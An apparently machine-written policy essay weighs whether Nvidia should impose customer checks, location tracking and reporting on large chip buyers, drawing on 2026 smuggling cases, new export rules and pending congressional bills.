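The privacy objection is strongest against customer lists. A cloud company's list shows who its best customers are and how fast they are growing, and Nvidia releases models that compete with some of those customers' models. Nvidia could limit this problem by having an outside auditor hold the lists and tell Nvidia only whether a buyer had passed. Location data reveals much less, though a military customer may still want to keep a data centre's location secret.

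Buyers can circumvent each of these measures, but the measures cover some of each other's gaps. A shell company may pass a customer check and then fail to produce the chips for an inspector. A customer that keeps the chips where they are supposed to be but rents them to a forbidden user will pass a location check, but may have to falsify its customer records. A buyer could evade all the measures, but doing so takes more people and leaves more evidence than evading one.

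Lost sales are a serious concern if rivals impose no conditions. Some buyers would switch to AMD or Huawei chips, and Nvidia would lose both revenue and information about those buyers. The effect should be small for now. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, notes that demand still exceeds supply, so a chip that Nvidia refuses to one buyer can go to another. The concern will grow if the shortage ends, which is a reason to extend such rules to every chipmaker by then.

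The most persuasive objection to covering the compute Nvidia sells is that it would make the company a gatekeeper. If Nvidia could refuse to sell chips on safety grounds, it could use safety as a pretext to punish a developer that bought from a rival. It would also make decisions about public safety without being accountable to the public. But Nvidia already decides which companies grow by choosing who gets scarce chips, and it doesn't publish how it chooses. A published rule that applied equally to all large buyers would limit that power more than it added to it, especially if someone outside Nvidia decided whether a developer's framework was adequate.

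Nvidia should start with customer checks and reports of large orders rather than refusing sales. These measures leave the decision to block a sale to a government, need no new hardware and would put little burden on honest buyers.

### The scale of smuggling

The best evidence on whether suppliers can control chips comes from American export rules, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records.

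In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report. 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* reports charges against a founder and two other employees of Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. A court may reject these accusations.

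The alleged quantity matters for safety as well as trade. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, more than enough to train a model using 10²⁶ operations in three months. The same sum is about 2% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue, so a diversion large enough to supply a frontier developer would barely show in its sales figures.

Another investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said that Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any, but was investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, and after a time it "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

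Nvidia's inspectors noticed a warning sign that they would have missed by checking only the paperwork, and Nvidia was able to stop further sales. But it had already delivered the chips, and it would have been in a stronger position if the contract had required Megaspeed to open any box on request.

The case also shows why the people who check customers need some independence. Huang acknowledged a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government. He denied sharing sensitive information about the company, but even if nothing improper followed, a board can't manage a conflict of interest it doesn't know about.

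Huang conceded at the hearing that computers containing Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says he had not acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, and CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that he planned to deny that it had knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips. A company can obey every export rule and still not know where its products end up if the rules don't require it to track them after the sale.

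### What Nvidia began doing in November 2026

Nvidia introduced more conditions in one month than it has ever suggested for chips in its safety framework. Most of the new conditions affect neoclouds, newer cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power.

In early November, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). By 26 November, sellers of its chips had told neoclouds that they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited by Stan (2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

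Nvidia also began asking neoclouds who their customers were and how much capacity each one needed before it allocated any chips. Faisal attributes this to a report in The Information and adds that Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements. Nvidia can reportedly take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, so its motive may be partly to avoid wasting scarce chips.

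A safety promise would need these same customer checks. They show that Nvidia can identify its customers' customers when it wants to, which makes the complexity of the supply chain a weaker excuse. But Nvidia uses them to find out whether the user is Chinese. It doesn't ask whether the user tests its models for dangerous abilities, so an American developer with no safety framework would pass easily.

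On 30 November Nvidia added a location requirement. Non-US neoclouds will have to use Fleet Intelligence, free software that helps customers show the identity and location of their chips during government audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software also monitors the health of a customer's systems and uses cryptography to check the chips for tampering. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it estimates location from communication delays and data the servers report about themselves.

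Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is less than a tenth of what it sells in a quarter, even by the conservative estimate above. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, which leaves out American companies and the largest clouds. Smugglers have no reason to install the software, so the software's main value is in helping investigators identify honest customers and concentrate on the rest.

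After announcing the tool in December 2025, Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Some sellers worry about the burden on honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, of the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was still willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. This suggests that tracking could appeal to buyers if proving where their chips are helped them get chips sooner.

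Nvidia's board has also created a committee on national security and export controls, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to both the board and the chief executive. It is forming a team to test the national security risks of its products, services and customers. The same staff could ask large buyers whether they have safety frameworks, but Nvidia's announcement doesn't include that task.

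### Export rules and the bills before Congress

American policy on chip exports has changed repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, its second most advanced chip at the time, to China in return for a 25% charge, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s there, but still made $2.4 billion in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. That is about 2% of its revenue.

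On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department closed another gap, which had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad when they couldn't buy them. Overseas data centres now need an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points that American export rules already use, an H100 counts for about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Martin reports that the new rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

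This rule limits where compute goes and also who can use it, which location verification can't do. A cloud company can comply only if it knows who its large customers are, so the law now requires some of Nvidia's buyers to do a form of customer check.

Congress is considering stricter measures. These are the ones that bear most directly on Nvidia, as they stood in the first days of December:

| Measure | What it would do | Status | Nvidia's position |
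|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern | Left out of last year's defence bill | Lobbied against it |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months, and let Congress block other licences | Leaders agreed to add it to this year's defence bill | Lobbied against the similar GAIN AI Act; now says Congress should set limits |
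| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Leaders agreed to add it to this year's defence bill | Its trade group opposed it; Nvidia privately said it was feasible |
| Remote access rule | Require licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies | In force | Supports it and wants Congress to put it into law |

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the bills on the day of Huang's hearing, giving them the last approval they needed to join the defence package. A third bill in the package would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so these measures have a good chance of becoming law, though lawmakers could still change them. In an opinion column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argues for a defence bill that doesn't harm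 the chip industry.

Nvidia's record on tracking is inconsistent. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for software.

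As drafted, the bill would accept inspections of facilities, statements by the company or signals from the chip. Only the last option requires a chip to report its location when it comes online, and none requires a kill switch. Reber's objection to backdoors is therefore not a reason to oppose the whole bill.

Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act much harder. Senator Jim Banks said at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill. Nvidia is entitled to oppose a law it thinks is harmful, but a company that helps shape the rules shares some responsibility for what they leave out.

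None of these measures would require a buyer to have a safety framework. If Congress passed them all, Nvidia could comply and still sell 100,000 chips to an American company that had never tested a model for severe risks. The measures are designed to preserve an American lead over China, the same aim Feith (2026) cited in defending export controls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Slowing China may or may not make AI safer, but it does not address careless developers in the United States.

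### What suppliers do in other trades

Banks are the usual model for customer checks. An American bank must verify a customer's identity, report cash transactions above $10,000 and tell the Treasury about suspicious activity. It doesn't have to prove that the customer committed a crime, because investigators do that. Nvidia could likewise report large or strange orders and leave the judgement to a public body. To avoid being reported, criminals split large sums into deposits just under $10,000. Buyers could do the same with orders, so Nvidia would need to add up the orders of related companies, as banks do with linked deposits.

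Companies that make synthetic DNA are a closer comparison, because their product has many good uses and a few catastrophic ones. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, check both the customer and the DNA sequence before they fill an order, a practice they began voluntarily. A sequence can show that an order is dangerous if it matches part of a known pathogen. A chip order contains no such evidence, so Nvidia would have to rely more on what it knows about the buyer.

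When companies screen DNA orders voluntarily, a refused customer can try a company that doesn't screen. Nvidia's promise would leave a similar but smaller gap, because a developer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has very few other suppliers.

### What would settle the question

The smuggling cases could show which measures work. Once the Super Micro prosecution and the Megaspeed investigations finish, someone could go through the records order by order to see when each check would first have raised an alarm. If a customer check would have caught most of the diverted chips before delivery, Nvidia has little reason not to promise one. If the buyers had convincing papers and real data centres, more of the effort should go into inspections and location checks.

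Nvidia could test Fleet Intelligence more directly by giving an independent team a few hundred chips and several months to move them, disguise their location or copy their keys. It could then publish how many chips the software lost track of. It would be reasonable to keep the successful methods secret until Nvidia had fixed the weaknesses they exposed. A good result would also help Nvidia in Congress, where lawmakers are deciding how much tracking to require but have no public figures on how well it works.

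Nvidia can also measure lost sales. Non-US neoclouds now face conditions that American ones don't, so Nvidia can compare how many in each group switch to other chips over the next year. If few switch, it can't easily argue that customer checks would drive buyers to its rivals. The comparison would need some care, because the new export rules may also lead foreign companies to buy less.

The hardest question is how much compute a dangerous model needs. If developers continue to reach each new ability first with very large clusters, a supplier that reports large orders can give governments months of warning. If a few thousand rented chips are enough, Nvidia will learn little from its orders, and the cloud companies that rent them out will be better placed to notice. Magic's results suggest that the compute needed for models behind the frontier is falling quickly, so Nvidia's commitments should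 cover its cloud customers' checks as well as its own.
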